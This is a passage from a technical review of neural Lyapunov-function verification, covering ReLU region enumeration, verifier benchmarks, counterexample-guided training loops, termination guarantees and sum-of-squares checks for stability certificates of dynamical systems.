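For example, take the system x₁′ = −x₁ + ½x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ − ½x₁, which spirals into the origin, and let V = |x₁| + |x₂|. Four ReLU neurons can represent this V, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The activation regions are the four quadrants. Where both variables are positive, the gradient is (1, 1) and V′ = −1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. Where x₁ is negative and x₂ positive, the gradient is (−1, 1) and V′ = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂. Each expression for V′ is negative in its quadrant, and the other two quadrants follow by symmetry.

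V has no gradient on the boundary between regions. Yarbrough and colleagues therefore define decrease with the upper Dini derivative, which measures how V changes in the direction the system is moving:

D⁺V(x) = lim sup, as δ falls to 0, of [V(x + δf(x)) − V(x)] / δ

At the state (0, 1), f is (½, −1), so the system moves into the first quadrant. The Dini derivative there is −0.5, the same value that the first quadrant's formula gives.

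Yarbrough and colleagues argue that if V′ is negative inside every region, the boundaries don't need a separate check. A trajectory could then avoid converging only by following boundaries at a constant value of V, and they reason that this would require sharp turns, which a smooth system can't make. This argument has a gap in three or more dimensions, where a trajectory can circle forever inside one flat boundary. For example, let M be the largest of |x₃|, |x₁|/2 and |x₂|/2, and let V = M + max(0, M − 1). Suppose the system pulls states towards the origin with a strength that drops to zero only on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, x₃ = 1, and rotates states near that circle about the x₃ axis. V then falls inside every region, but a trajectory that starts on the circle stays there. The gap shouldn't affect actual certificates, because the program bounds V′ on each region, including its boundaries.

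The equilibrium must be a corner of the regions around it, because an affine function on a region can have a strict minimum only at a corner. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by setting the first layer's biases to zero, so that all its hyperplanes pass through the equilibrium.

### The mixed-integer method

Earlier verifiers used the same structure without listing the regions. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) gives every neuron a binary variable, 1 for on and 0 for off, and uses linear inequalities to relate the neuron's output to this variable. A mixed-integer solver then finds the state with the largest violation, and the candidate passes if that violation is zero.

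The solver requires the whole problem, including the dynamics, to be piecewise affine. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that already have this form. Dai and colleagues worked in discrete time and trained a second network to approximate the system's dynamics.

On small regions, Dai and colleagues' counterexample-guided loop took 8 seconds on average for a pendulum and 16 minutes for a planar quadrotor. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, it hadn't finished after five days, although a different training method succeeded in 66 hours. The twelve-dimensional proof applies only to the network that approximates the original equations. When they simulated the equations themselves, V sometimes rose. A closer approximation would have required a network too large for the solver, which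 in the worst case has to try every combination of the binary variables.

### How Hyperlyve lists and checks the regions

Hyperlyve keeps the original equations and lists the regions explicitly:

1. Pick a state in the domain and see which first-layer neurons are on. Each neuron gives one linear inequality, and together with the edges of the domain these describe the region around that state.
2. Find the inequalities that form the region's flat sides, or facets, and discard the redundant ones. The same calculation gives the region's corners.
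3. Cross each facet by switching the neuron behind it. Solve a small linear program to confirm that there is a region of nonzero size on the other side, and record its on-off pattern so that it isn't visited twice. Continue until there are no new neighbours.
4. Inside each first-layer region, repeat the process for the second layer, and so on. The inputs to the second layer are affine there, so its neurons also switch along flat surfaces.
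5. On each final region, check that V is positive at every corner except the equilibrium.
6. Run a quick search for a state where V′ is zero or positive. If it finds none, use branch-and-bound to prove that V′ is negative on the region.

In the four-quadrant example, each axis is the switching boundary for two neurons, so crossing it switches both at once. Many hyperplanes also meet at the equilibrium. Some older programs can't handle such coincidences.

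The regions inside one first-layer region never overlap those inside another, so separate processor cores can process different first-layer regions without sharing a list of visited regions.

In the last step, bound propagation works on boxes, but activation regions usually have slanted sides. The program therefore computes a linear upper bound on V′ over a box around the region, then maximises that bound over the region alone. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit on a spacecraft docking problem that requires the same kind of proof. The bound reached +23.1 at a corner of the box outside the region, but it was at most −0.82 within the region, which completed the proof without any splitting.

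Moving between regions takes fairly little computation, even as the dimension grows. Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that a region in n dimensions has at most 2n neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. Corners are a bigger problem because they can far outnumber facets. A ten-dimensional cube, for example, has 20 facets but 1,024 corners. Linear programs can check positivity without listing the corners, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better way to find facets in higher dimensions too.

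To test the listing on its own, Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with two other programs. One is Relucent, by Gaines and Bi. The other is RPM, which Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, extended to find regions of attraction for systems with piecewise-affine dynamics. The networks include Lyapunov functions, controllers and a model of a three-dimensional shape. Times are in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

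| Network | Inputs | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 236 | 2.7 | 105 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 280,217 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 78 |
| Lorenz Lyapunov function | 3 | 8,222 | wrong result | 20 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny (shape) | 3 | 31,168 | 97 | 72 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 39,835 | 350 | 1,212 | 8.0 |
| Epidemic Lyapunov function | 6 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
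| LunarLander | 8 | 734 | 3.8 | 37 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 940 |

Yarbrough and colleagues claim a speedup of more than 150 times, which matches the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. Another program was faster on three of the smaller networks. Hyperlyve takes about as long on 236 regions as on 8,222, so most of the 4.6 seconds is probably fixed overhead. Its advantage is clearest on the largest networks, which only Hyperlyve finished.

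### How many regions there are

The number of hyperplanes and the state dimension set a limit on the number of regions in a one-layer network. With m hyperplanes in n dimensions, the maximum is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m hyperplanes. For 24 hyperplanes, this is 301 regions in two dimensions, 190,051 in six and 4,540,386 in ten.

The networks that Hyperlyve certified for the epidemic model also have 24 neurons, in three layers of eight, but they have only 256 regions in six dimensions and 107 in ten. Depth doesn't explain the low counts. The switching surfaces of later layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers, and Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, found that a deep network can have more regions than any one-layer network of the same size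 only if it has more neurons than inputs, as these networks do.

Typical networks have far fewer activation patterns than the maximum for deep networks, but the typical number still grows quickly with dimension. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that the average number at the start of training is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. For 24 neurons and ten inputs, that bound is 6 × 10¹³, so it doesn't explain a count as low as 107 either.

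The geometry of the epidemic model explains much more. The hyperplanes of the first layer pass through the equilibrium, which removes some regions. The equilibrium is also at a corner of the domain, so the epidemic occupies only one of the 2ⁿ parts into which the signs of the n variables divide space. The table shows how much each fact would reduce the count for a single layer of 24 neurons:

| State dimension | Maximum | All hyperplanes through the equilibrium | Average in one of the 2ⁿ parts | Certified epidemic network |
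|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 301 | 48 | 13 | not tested |
| 6 | 190,051 | 89,104 | 4,581 | 256 |
| 10 | 4,540,386 | 3,396,320 | 113,506 | 107 |

In ten dimensions, passing all the hyperplanes through the equilibrium removes only a quarter of the regions, and keeping only one part of space removes nearly all the rest. The layers' small size explains much of the remaining gap. Eight hyperplanes through one point make at most 256 regions in ten dimensions, of which an average of about 175 lie in each part that they share. Later layers could divide these regions further, but the final count of 107 suggests they added little.

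Training probably helped as well. Some weighted sum of the infected shares is a Lyapunov function for this epidemic, and a single affine piece is enough to represent it. A network that learns something close to this sum needs few kinks inside the domain. If all of a first-layer neuron's weights have the same sign, its hyperplane doesn't enter the domain.

Networks for other systems come much closer to the maximum. The certified network for the Lorenz system had 48 neurons and 10,868 regions, while 48 hyperplanes in three dimensions make at most 18,473. *HyParLyVe* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the method for one-layer networks, studied two coupled oscillators with four state variables. Its 80-neuron candidate had 876,655 regions, more than half of the maximum of 1,666,981.

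### The same functions with three verifiers

To find out whether listing the regions is worth the effort, Yarbrough and colleagues gave finished, valid Lyapunov functions to three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck had taken first and second place in the 2026 neural network verification competition. Both checked the whole domain at once, and α,β-CROWN had a GPU. Hyperlyve ran on 64 processor cores. The times, in seconds, are for a single check without training:

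| System | State dimension | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable polynomial system, small domain | 2 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Same system, large domain | 2 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 143 |
| Epidemic | 3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
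| Epidemic | 4 | 15.5 | over 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Epidemic | 5 | 140 | over 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Epidemic | 6 | 21.8 | over 3,600 | 3.4 |
| Epidemic | 7 to 10 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 3.2 to 3.3 |

From seven dimensions up, Hyperlyve took about three seconds, while neither of the other two verifiers finished within an hour. All three checked the same V, so differences in training can't explain the gap. Hyperlyve takes about as long on the two-variable system, so its times here are probably mostly overhead too.

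The comparison favours Hyperlyve in one respect, because ReLU candidates are awkward for verifiers that split the domain into boxes. The gradient jumps at every hyperplane, so the verifier has to allow for both gradients in any box that straddles one. If the hyperplane is slanted, some boxes will straddle it however often the verifier splits them. Near the equilibrium, where the first-layer hyperplanes meet, the verifier may have to allow for many combinations at once, including some that never occur. The results therefore show that listing the regions is the better way to check these ReLU functions, but not that it beats bound propagation on smooth or quadratic candidates.

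Checking the whole domain can succeed above six dimensions. Wayment and colleagues tested V = |x₁| + … + |xₙ| on a system of unconnected variables, xᵢ′ = −xᵢ³. In ten dimensions, α,β-CROWN finished in 740 seconds and their own method took 115 seconds. This V has 2ⁿ regions, so their method had 1,024 to check.

### Larger networks and harder dynamics

The best test of harder dynamics in a higher dimension is another epidemic model, with eight communities and a neural controller. Without the controller, the infection would not die out. V has three layers of twelve neurons and 2,710 regions. Yarbrough and colleagues used the Fit-LRP method to check that V decreases on every region, which took 81 seconds on 64 cores, or about 70 minutes on one. α,β-CROWN took about seven hours on a GPU to check the whole domain and examined 127 million boxes, compared with 38,356 for Fit-LRP.

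Most of that gain comes from checking each region separately. When Yarbrough and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN this way, it finished in 101 minutes on a single processor core, about four times as fast as the GPU run on the whole domain.

Some regions are still much harder than others. On the robot arm, V′ came within 0.00005 of zero in one region, where α,β-CROWN needed 36,372 boxes, 13 times as many as in the next hardest region. Using the exact shape of the region for the final bound cut the number of boxes to 1,890 and the time from 103 seconds to about 10.

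These checks took an average of 1.5 seconds of processor time per region for the controlled epidemic and 2.7 seconds for the arm. At those rates, checking a network with 4.5 million regions, the maximum for 24 hyperplanes in ten dimensions, would take about 1.2 to 2.2 days on 64 cores. That is feasible for one final proof, but not for a loop that repeats it many times. Adding neurons would soon make even a single check impractical, because 48 hyperplanes in ten dimensions can create up to about 8.7 billion regions.

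The number of regions a certificate needs depends on the system. If the earlier spiralling system turns faster, with x₁′ = −x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂ − 10x₁, the state moves almost in circles, so the level sets of V have to be nearly round. Any piecewise-affine V then needs at least 32 pieces around the equilibrium, where four were enough before. For several such oscillators side by side, a natural choice of V is the sum of one 32-piece function per oscillator. This sum has 32,768 regions for three oscillators, which have six state variables, and about 34 million for five, which have ten. A cleverer construction may need fewer, but a lightly damped machine is unlikely to be as easy to certify as an epidemic model for which one piece is enough.

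## How does slow checking hold up the whole training loop?

Counterexample-guided training repeats the check in every round, so a slow verifier delays training many times over. If the loop takes K rounds, the total time is

T = (L₁ + C₁) + (L₂ + C₂) + … + (L_K + C_K)

where Lₖ is the time the learner spends training in round k and Cₖ is the time the verifier spends checking the result. A higher state dimension can increase all three quantities. C grows for the reasons in the earlier sections. L grows because the learner needs more samples and often a larger network. K can grow because V has more places to go wrong, while each counterexample mainly corrects V near one state.

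Which step is slowest depends on the method. For the cartpole, one complete check with α,β-CROWN took 21 hours, so ten such checks would take almost nine days. For a ten-variable system, Zou and colleagues found a short formula that dReal verified in 2 milliseconds, but finding it took almost 18 hours. They attribute the long run to the larger space of possible formulas and to the search for violations during training.

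Only the last round needs a complete check, so the loop's running time also depends heavily on how long it takes to find violations in candidates that fail.

### Why violations become hard to find

Suppose V violates a condition only inside a small box that spans 5% of the domain along each axis. The box's share of the domain is 0.05ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows:

| State dimension | Share of the domain | Expected hits from a million random samples | Samples needed for one expected hit |
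|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 6 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.016 | 64 million |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0000001 | 10 trillion |

In six dimensions, a million samples have a 1.6% chance of hitting the box at least once. Training makes the search harder because it shrinks the violations it doesn't remove, and halving the box's width along every axis divides its volume by 2ⁿ.

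Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they measured the small core around the equilibrium that their conditions leave out. They drew 50 million random states for each system, and none landed in the core in any of the three six-dimensional systems.

Some violations are much easier to hit. If V fails on a slab that spans 5% of one axis and the whole of every other, the slab fills 5% of the domain whatever the dimension. The calculation therefore applies best to the last few violations, after training has removed the large ones.

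A falsifier improves the odds by following gradients. The one that Li and colleagues use looks for states in the band c₁ < V < c₂ where V rises, and it scores each state by the smallest of three numbers:

V′(x), V(x) − c₁ and c₂ − V(x)

The score is positive only if all three are, which means the state is a violation inside the band. The program starts from many random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that raises its score. A starting state only needs to be on a slope that leads to a violation. If the slope leads instead to a local peak where the score is still negative, the search finds nothing from that start.

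### Early and late counterexamples

Yarbrough and colleagues measured how the search changes as training proceeds. They took one early and one late candidate that had failed during training and timed three verifiers on each. The times are in seconds:

| System | State dimension | Stage | First counterexample, α,β-CROWN | First counterexample, Vibecheck | First counterexample, Hyperlyve | All regions, Hyperlyve | Counterexamples found by Hyperlyve |
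|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable polynomial system, large domain | 2 | early | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 7 |
| | | late | 7.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | early | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 221 |
| | | late | 47.3 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 1 |
| Robot arm | 4 | early | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 136 | 545 |
| | | late | 3,160 | over 3,600 | 13.2 | 125 | 1 |

The early candidate for the robot arm fails in 545 activation regions, so almost any search finds a violation within seconds. The late candidate fails in a single region, and α,β-CROWN took 1,200 times as long to find it. That search lasted about as long as Hyperlyve's entire training loop on the arm.

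The slowdown is larger in the systems with more variables, but this is only weak evidence that dimension causes it, because the arm also has the most complicated equations. The comparison also leaves out the epidemic model, the only system that Yarbrough and colleagues tested at several sizes.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck stop at the first violation, while Hyperlyve goes on to check every region. Early in training, this is a good use of time. On the arm it took 136 seconds to find 545 counterexamples, or a quarter of a second each, compared with 2.6 seconds for one from α,β-CROWN. Late in training, Hyperlyve found the only counterexample after 13 seconds and spent almost two more minutes on regions where nothing was wrong.

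Yarbrough and colleagues argue that counterexamples from across the domain also make each round of training more useful. This is plausible, since training on one violation at a time may fix it and leave hundreds of others. However, they didn't run the same loop with a single counterexample per round, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Mild violations

Another disadvantage of SMT solvers inside the loop is that they look for any violation rather than the worst one, and a state where V′ is barely positive gives the learner little information.

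The two-variable system from the first section shows how much the choice of counterexample can affect the number of rounds. On the disc of radius 100, the candidate V = x₁² + cx₂² becomes valid when c passes a threshold of about 2499. Suppose c starts at 2400 and the learner raises it only as far as each counterexample requires. If the verifier always returns the state where V′ is largest, c reaches 2495 after one round and is within 0.01 of the threshold after two. If it returns milder violations that each close half the remaining gap, getting that close takes 14 rounds.

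Zou and colleagues compared four ways of finding counterexamples on a system with six state variables. They used three random seeds and limited each run to four hours or 250 rounds of training:

| Source of counterexamples | Successful runs | Average time to train | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global optimiser | 100% | 8,399 s | 1.67 s |
| Random sampling | 100% | 5,684 s | 15.93 s |
| Root finding | 0% | – | – |
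| dReal | 0% | – | – |

They report that dReal mostly returned mild violations, which gave training little direction. Each call also took longer as the candidates improved, until training stalled for hours on the solver. The experiment can't show whether the mild violations or the slow calls caused the failure, because slow calls alone could have used up the four hours. Root finding also produced mostly mild violations and failed, but the root-finding methods they used are inaccurate above five dimensions.

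The success of random sampling is consistent with the volume calculation because these candidates were short formulas, not networks. A wrong formula often fails over a large part of the domain, whereas a network has enough weights to be right almost everywhere and wrong in one small spot. Zou and colleagues expect sampling to become less effective on larger systems, and they think a network's many weights would make the trouble with SMT solvers worse.

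Other loops focus on the worst violations. Yarbrough and colleagues start a local optimiser at each state where V fails to decrease and train on the worst violation it finds nearby. Li and colleagues limit the length of their list of counterexamples and drop the mildest when it is full.

### Search first, verify last

Many recent methods therefore use a falsifier during training and save the verifier for the end. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains why for a related problem, in which a network identifies the states from which a controller can keep the system safe forever. A newly trained network has many counterexamples, but the verifier finds only one per call. In a system with four state variables, verifying even a fairly small network could take more than two hours. The method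 first searches for counterexamples in large batches and calls the verifier only when the search finds almost nothing.

They also found that ordinary gradient searches work poorly along the edge of the safe set, where many violations lie. A step towards a worse violation often leaves the set, so the search has to take tiny steps. They turn the search direction until it runs along the edge, which allows longer steps.

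With these changes they verified networks for nine control tasks with two to six state variables, after replacing the nonlinear parts of the equations with neural networks. But they list four ways in which training can still fail:

- The search keeps finding counterexamples that training can't eliminate, perhaps because the network forgets earlier corrections.
- The search finds nothing, but the verifier rejects the network every time.
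- The verifier runs out of time.
- Training removes so many states from the safe set that nothing is left.

Only the first of these is caused by slow verification. In the second, the falsifier has become too weak to find counterexamples, so the loop again gets only one from each long verifier call.

Removing violations takes longer in higher dimensions even with a falsifier. Li and colleagues train in two stages. The first estimates the region of attraction, and the second is a counterexample-guided loop with a gradient search. These are average times in seconds over their systems of each size:

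| State dimension | Systems | First stage | Removing violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1,350 | 161 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,421 | 3,183 |
| 6 | 3 | 6,313 | 11,473 |

When the state grows from two dimensions to six, the first stage takes about five times as long and removing violations takes about 70 times as long. Removing violations therefore rises from 11% to 65% of the training time. Li and colleagues note that the time needed to remove violations also depends on how close to the equilibrium they require V to decrease, and it varied widely between runs on the planar quadrotor.

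### When the loop fails without a slow verifier

Li and colleagues also tested the counterexample-guided loop without the first stage, and it succeeded in 0% of runs on both the cartpole and the planar quadrotor. The controllers it produced failed even a test on simulated trajectories. Since this loop used the fast gradient search, slow checking can't explain the failure. According to Li and colleagues, a learner without a good starting point can't easily eliminate the counterexamples, which accumulate during training.

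The first stage gives the loop a controller and a V that already nearly work. It trains on a mixture of states inside the current estimate of the region of attraction and states near or beyond its edge. Random sampling rarely produces this mixture, because the region of attraction the method eventually found for the cartpole fills less than 1% of the training domain. When Li and colleagues kept both stages but replaced their sampling with random sampling, the success rate was again 0%.

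The first stage isn't enough by itself either. Controllers trained with it alone passed the trajectory test in every run, but the falsifier always found violations of the Lyapunov conditions. With both stages, every cartpole run passed formal verification, and the falsifier found no violations in any quadrotor run.

On the three-dimensional quadrotor, whose state has twelve dimensions, the second stage was the problem. The first stage took 79 minutes, less than on any of the six-dimensional systems, and consistently produced a working controller. But even a long second stage often left violations. Instant verification would have made these easier to find, but the learner would still have had to remove them without creating new ones.

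### Does the loop ever have to stop?

The basic loop may never stop, because there are infinitely many weight settings and each counterexample may rule out only a few of them. In the example with the coefficient c, a learner that always closes half the remaining gap never reaches the threshold. Requiring V to decrease by a small margin solves the problem in that example, but not for networks in general.

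To guarantee that the training loop ends, some methods restrict V to functions that are linear in their adjustable parameters, such as V = ½xᵀΘx, where the parameters are the entries of the symmetric matrix Θ. At any fixed state, the conditions V > 0 and V′ < 0 are then linear inequalities in these parameters. Each counterexample therefore rules out all parameters on one side of a hyperplane, including those of the candidate that failed.

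Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, choose each new candidate near the middle of what remains, at a point called the analytic centre. A cut there can't just shave off a thin slice at the edge. If the d parameters start in a cube with sides of length 1, a known theorem says that the search can stop after k rounds once

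γ²/d ≥ [½ + 2d · ln(1 + (k + 1)/(8d²))] / (2d + k + 1)

By then, the learner has either found a valid V or shown that the valid parameters contain no ball of radius γ. In the second case, a valid V of this form may still exist, but some small change to its parameters would make it invalid.

The limit on the number of rounds is very large. A quadratic V has n(n + 1)/2 parameters, which is 3 in two dimensions, 21 in six and 55 in ten. With γ = 0.1, the theorem allows up to about 8,800 rounds in two dimensions, 424,000 in six and 2.9 million in ten. Hsieh and colleagues capped their own runs at 40 rounds. With three parameters, 40 rounds rule out only balls of radius 0.45 or more, in a cube where the largest possible ball has radius 0.5. In practice the limit didn't matter, because none of the runs they report took more than seven rounds.

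Neural networks don't fit this scheme, because their outputs aren't linear in the weights of the hidden layers. For example, swapping two neurons in a valid network gives another valid network, but averaging the two networks' weights makes those neurons identical, and the result may not be valid. A flat cut could therefore discard good networks along with bad ones. The guarantee does hold if training changes only the output weights, but the network then loses much of its flexibility.

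Hsieh and colleagues list several earlier methods with guaranteed termination, all of which need the system's equations. Theirs works on a black box, where the user can only choose a state x̄ and observe f(x̄). It also needs a known upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of f. This gives an upper bound on V′ at any nearby state x:

V′(x) ≤ ∇V(x) · f(x̄) + L · ‖∇V(x)‖ · ‖x − x̄‖

The verifier divides the domain into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with sampled states at the corners. If the bounds from the corners don't prove that V decreases everywhere in a triangle, the verifier samples f at a state where the bounds fail. If V rises there, the candidate is wrong and the learner proposes another. Otherwise, the new sample makes the triangles smaller and the verifier tries again. To ensure this ends, the method stops when a triangle that still fails is smaller than a preset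 size, and reports that it could neither prove nor disprove the candidate.

Limiting the number of rounds does not make each round faster. Hsieh and colleagues tested only systems with two or three variables, and in many of them the first candidate was already valid, so nearly all the work went into proving it. For one three-variable system, extending the region from radius 1 to radius 10 raised the number of samples from 1,007 to 37,675 and the time from 8 seconds to 47 minutes. On a pendulum with a neural controller, the method stopped without an answer after 78,182 samples. The controller reacts so sharply that L is around 10,000, and the method would have needed triangles smaller than the preset limit. When Hsieh and colleagues gave dReal the equations, it confirmed that the candidate was valid.

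## Is a simpler candidate worth what it gives up?

A simpler V speeds up every check in the loop, and for many published systems a quadratic, a polynomial or a short formula is enough. Verifiers often check such functions in seconds, even for some systems with ten state variables. But a simple function may certify only a small region, or none, and finding the right formula can take longer than checking a network.

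### How much a simple function can miss

The two-variable system from the first section, x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂, shows how large the loss can be. Its true region of attraction is the whole plane. The function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves this, because its Lie derivative is negative everywhere except at the origin:

V′ = −[x₁² + 2x₂² + x₁²x₂² + (x₁ − x₁x₂)²] / (1 + x₁²)

No polynomial can do the same. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, attribute this to fast growth far from the origin. While x₂ is above 1, x₁ grows. A trajectory from (10, 10) reaches about (8,103, 1) before x₁ begins to shrink, and one from (20, 20) reaches about (178 million, 1). The trajectory from (k, k) passes through (eᵏ⁻¹, 1), and V has to be lower there than at the start. But a polynomial's value at (k, k) grows only like a power of k, while its value at (eᵏ⁻¹, 1) grows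 exponentially unless it doesn't depend on x₁ along the line x₂ = 1. The same argument works on other horizontal lines, and a positive V can't be independent of x₁ on all of them. The logarithm turns exponential growth in x₁ into linear growth in V.

A quadratic fails much closer to the equilibrium. For V = px₁² + qx₂², a short calculation shows that V decreases throughout an ellipse V ≤ c only if the ellipse stays below x₂ = 2.6. Changing the weights p and q can make the certified ellipse wider, but can't extend it past that limit.

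Higher-degree polynomials can do better on bounded regions. Ahmadi and Parrilo cite a theorem by Peet that a polynomial system has a polynomial Lyapunov function on a bounded region if the system converges exponentially near the equilibrium, as this one does. The example shows that a low-degree polynomial may miss most of the region, but not that networks can certify something polynomials can't, because neural certificates also cover only bounded regions.

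For other systems a quadratic works well. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, take this example from the control literature:

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ + ⅓x₁³ − x₂

The published Lyapunov function has eight terms, with powers up to four. Fu and colleagues found a simpler one, V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which is valid on the same disc of radius 1.48 and well beyond it. Its Lie derivative is −V + ⅓x₁³(x₁ + 2x₂), which is negative throughout the ellipse V < 3 except at the origin. The system's two other equilibria, at x₁ = ±√3, lie on the boundary of this ellipse, so no larger sublevel set of this V could work. The true region of attraction extends further in other directions, and a richer V could certify more of it.

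A small certified region isn't always due to a simple V. For the planar quadrotor, Shi and colleagues used a quadratic V, as Yang and colleagues did, and certified a much larger region.

### A system that also defeats tanh networks

Some systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function even on a tiny region. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and checked the main result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. Its equations are cubic polynomials in two variables, but they are easier to read in terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ:

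r′ = r³(5 cos 2θ − 1), θ′ = r²

The state circles the origin, and its distance r from it can grow about 34-fold within a half-turn, but r ends each half-turn at about 4% of its starting value. V must decrease even while r grows, so its level sets must be very elongated. Liu and Fitzsimmons give the Lyapunov function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ), whose level sets reach 148 times as far along one diagonal as along the other.

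A polynomial can't change fast enough around the circle to offset the swings in r. Liu and Fitzsimmons measure the part of its relative change that repeats twice per turn. In their units, this part must be at least 1.5, but for a positive homogeneous polynomial of any degree it stays below 1.

The result also rules out every other real-analytic function, meaning one that equals its power series near each point. Tanh networks are analytic, so no tanh network of any size can satisfy the conditions all the way to the origin for this system. Tanh networks and polynomials can still satisfy them outside a small ball around the origin. ReLU networks aren't analytic, and one with enough linear pieces and no constant terms can satisfy the conditions at the origin too.

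Ratios of polynomials don't have this limitation. Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018), in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields*, proved that every stable system of this kind, with all terms of the same degree, has a Lyapunov function that is a ratio of two polynomials. For Liu and Fitzsimmons' system, one such function is

V = (x² + y²) · [(x² − xy + y²) / (x² + xy + y²)]⁵

But the dimension of a system and the degree of its equations don't limit how high the degree of the numerator may have to be.

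### Checking polynomials with sums of squares

The standard way to check a polynomial V is to write −V′ as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. Take the textbook system x₁′ = −6x₁ + 2x₂, x₂′ = 2x₁ − 6x₂ − 2x₂³, with V = x₁² + x₂². Then

−V′ = 12x₁² − 8x₁x₂ + 12x₂² + 4x₂⁴ = 4(x₁ − x₂)² + 8x₁² + 8x₂² + 4x₂⁴

The right side is zero only at the origin, so V decreases everywhere else in the plane. The proof needs no tolerance, excluded ball or splitting into boxes.

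To find such a sum automatically, a computer writes −V′ as zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials (here x₁, x₂ and x₂²) and Q is a symmetric matrix. If Q has no negative eigenvalues, −V′ is a sum of squares. Matching the coefficients on both sides gives linear equations for the entries of Q. Finding a suitable Q is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that has efficient solvers. The equations are also linear in the coefficients of V, so the solver can find V and prove that it works in one step, without a training loop.

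The size of the program depends on the state dimension and on the degree of V. For a system with cubic equations, the largest it can be is:

| State dimension | Rows of Q, quadratic V | Rows of Q, quartic V | Equations to match, quartic V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 84 | 924 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 8,008 |
| 20 | 231 | 1,771 | 230,230 |

For a fixed degree, these numbers grow like a power of n, not exponentially, but they still become a problem. At each step, a standard solver works with a square matrix that has one row per equation. For a quartic V in twenty dimensions, storing that matrix takes more than 400 gigabytes. In six dimensions the programs are small. The six-variable problem that Zou and colleagues' solver failed to solve needs only 28 rows if the polynomial they added was quadratic, so its size probably didn't cause the failure.

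The sum-of-squares test is efficient because it replaces the exact problem with an easier one. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that the exact problem is strongly NP-hard even when the system has cubic equations and the Lyapunov function is quadratic. But the test misses some valid functions, because some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo give a system that has a polynomial Lyapunov function, but none of the same degree that passes the test. Raising the degree may help, but it enlarges the program, and they show that the degree needed can be arbitrarily high even for cubic equations in two variables.

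On a bounded region, the test needs additional unknown polynomials. If the region is a sublevel set of V, these polynomials multiply the unknown V and the problem is no longer convex. Fixing V beforehand makes it convex again. In *Learning-enabled Polynomial Lyapunov Function Synthesis via High-Accuracy Counterexample-Guided Framework*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) get V from a network that expands into a polynomial, which they train in a counterexample-guided loop. The verifier then only has to solve the convex problem. They report better results than with either traditional sum-of-squares methods or polynomial networks checked by SMT solvers.

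However, semidefinite solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so the two sides of the equation match only approximately. A sum-of-squares result is a proof only if they match exactly or the margin is larger than the rounding error. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the method of Zhao and colleagues on eight systems. It produced certificates for seven under its own conditions, but only three of these passed when Cao and colleagues rechecked them without any relaxation.

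### Searching for short formulas

Zou and colleagues search for short formulas, which may include functions such as sines as well as powers. They use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to generate candidate formulas symbol by symbol. They train it from scratch for each system, using reinforcement learning to favour formulas that come closer to meeting the conditions.

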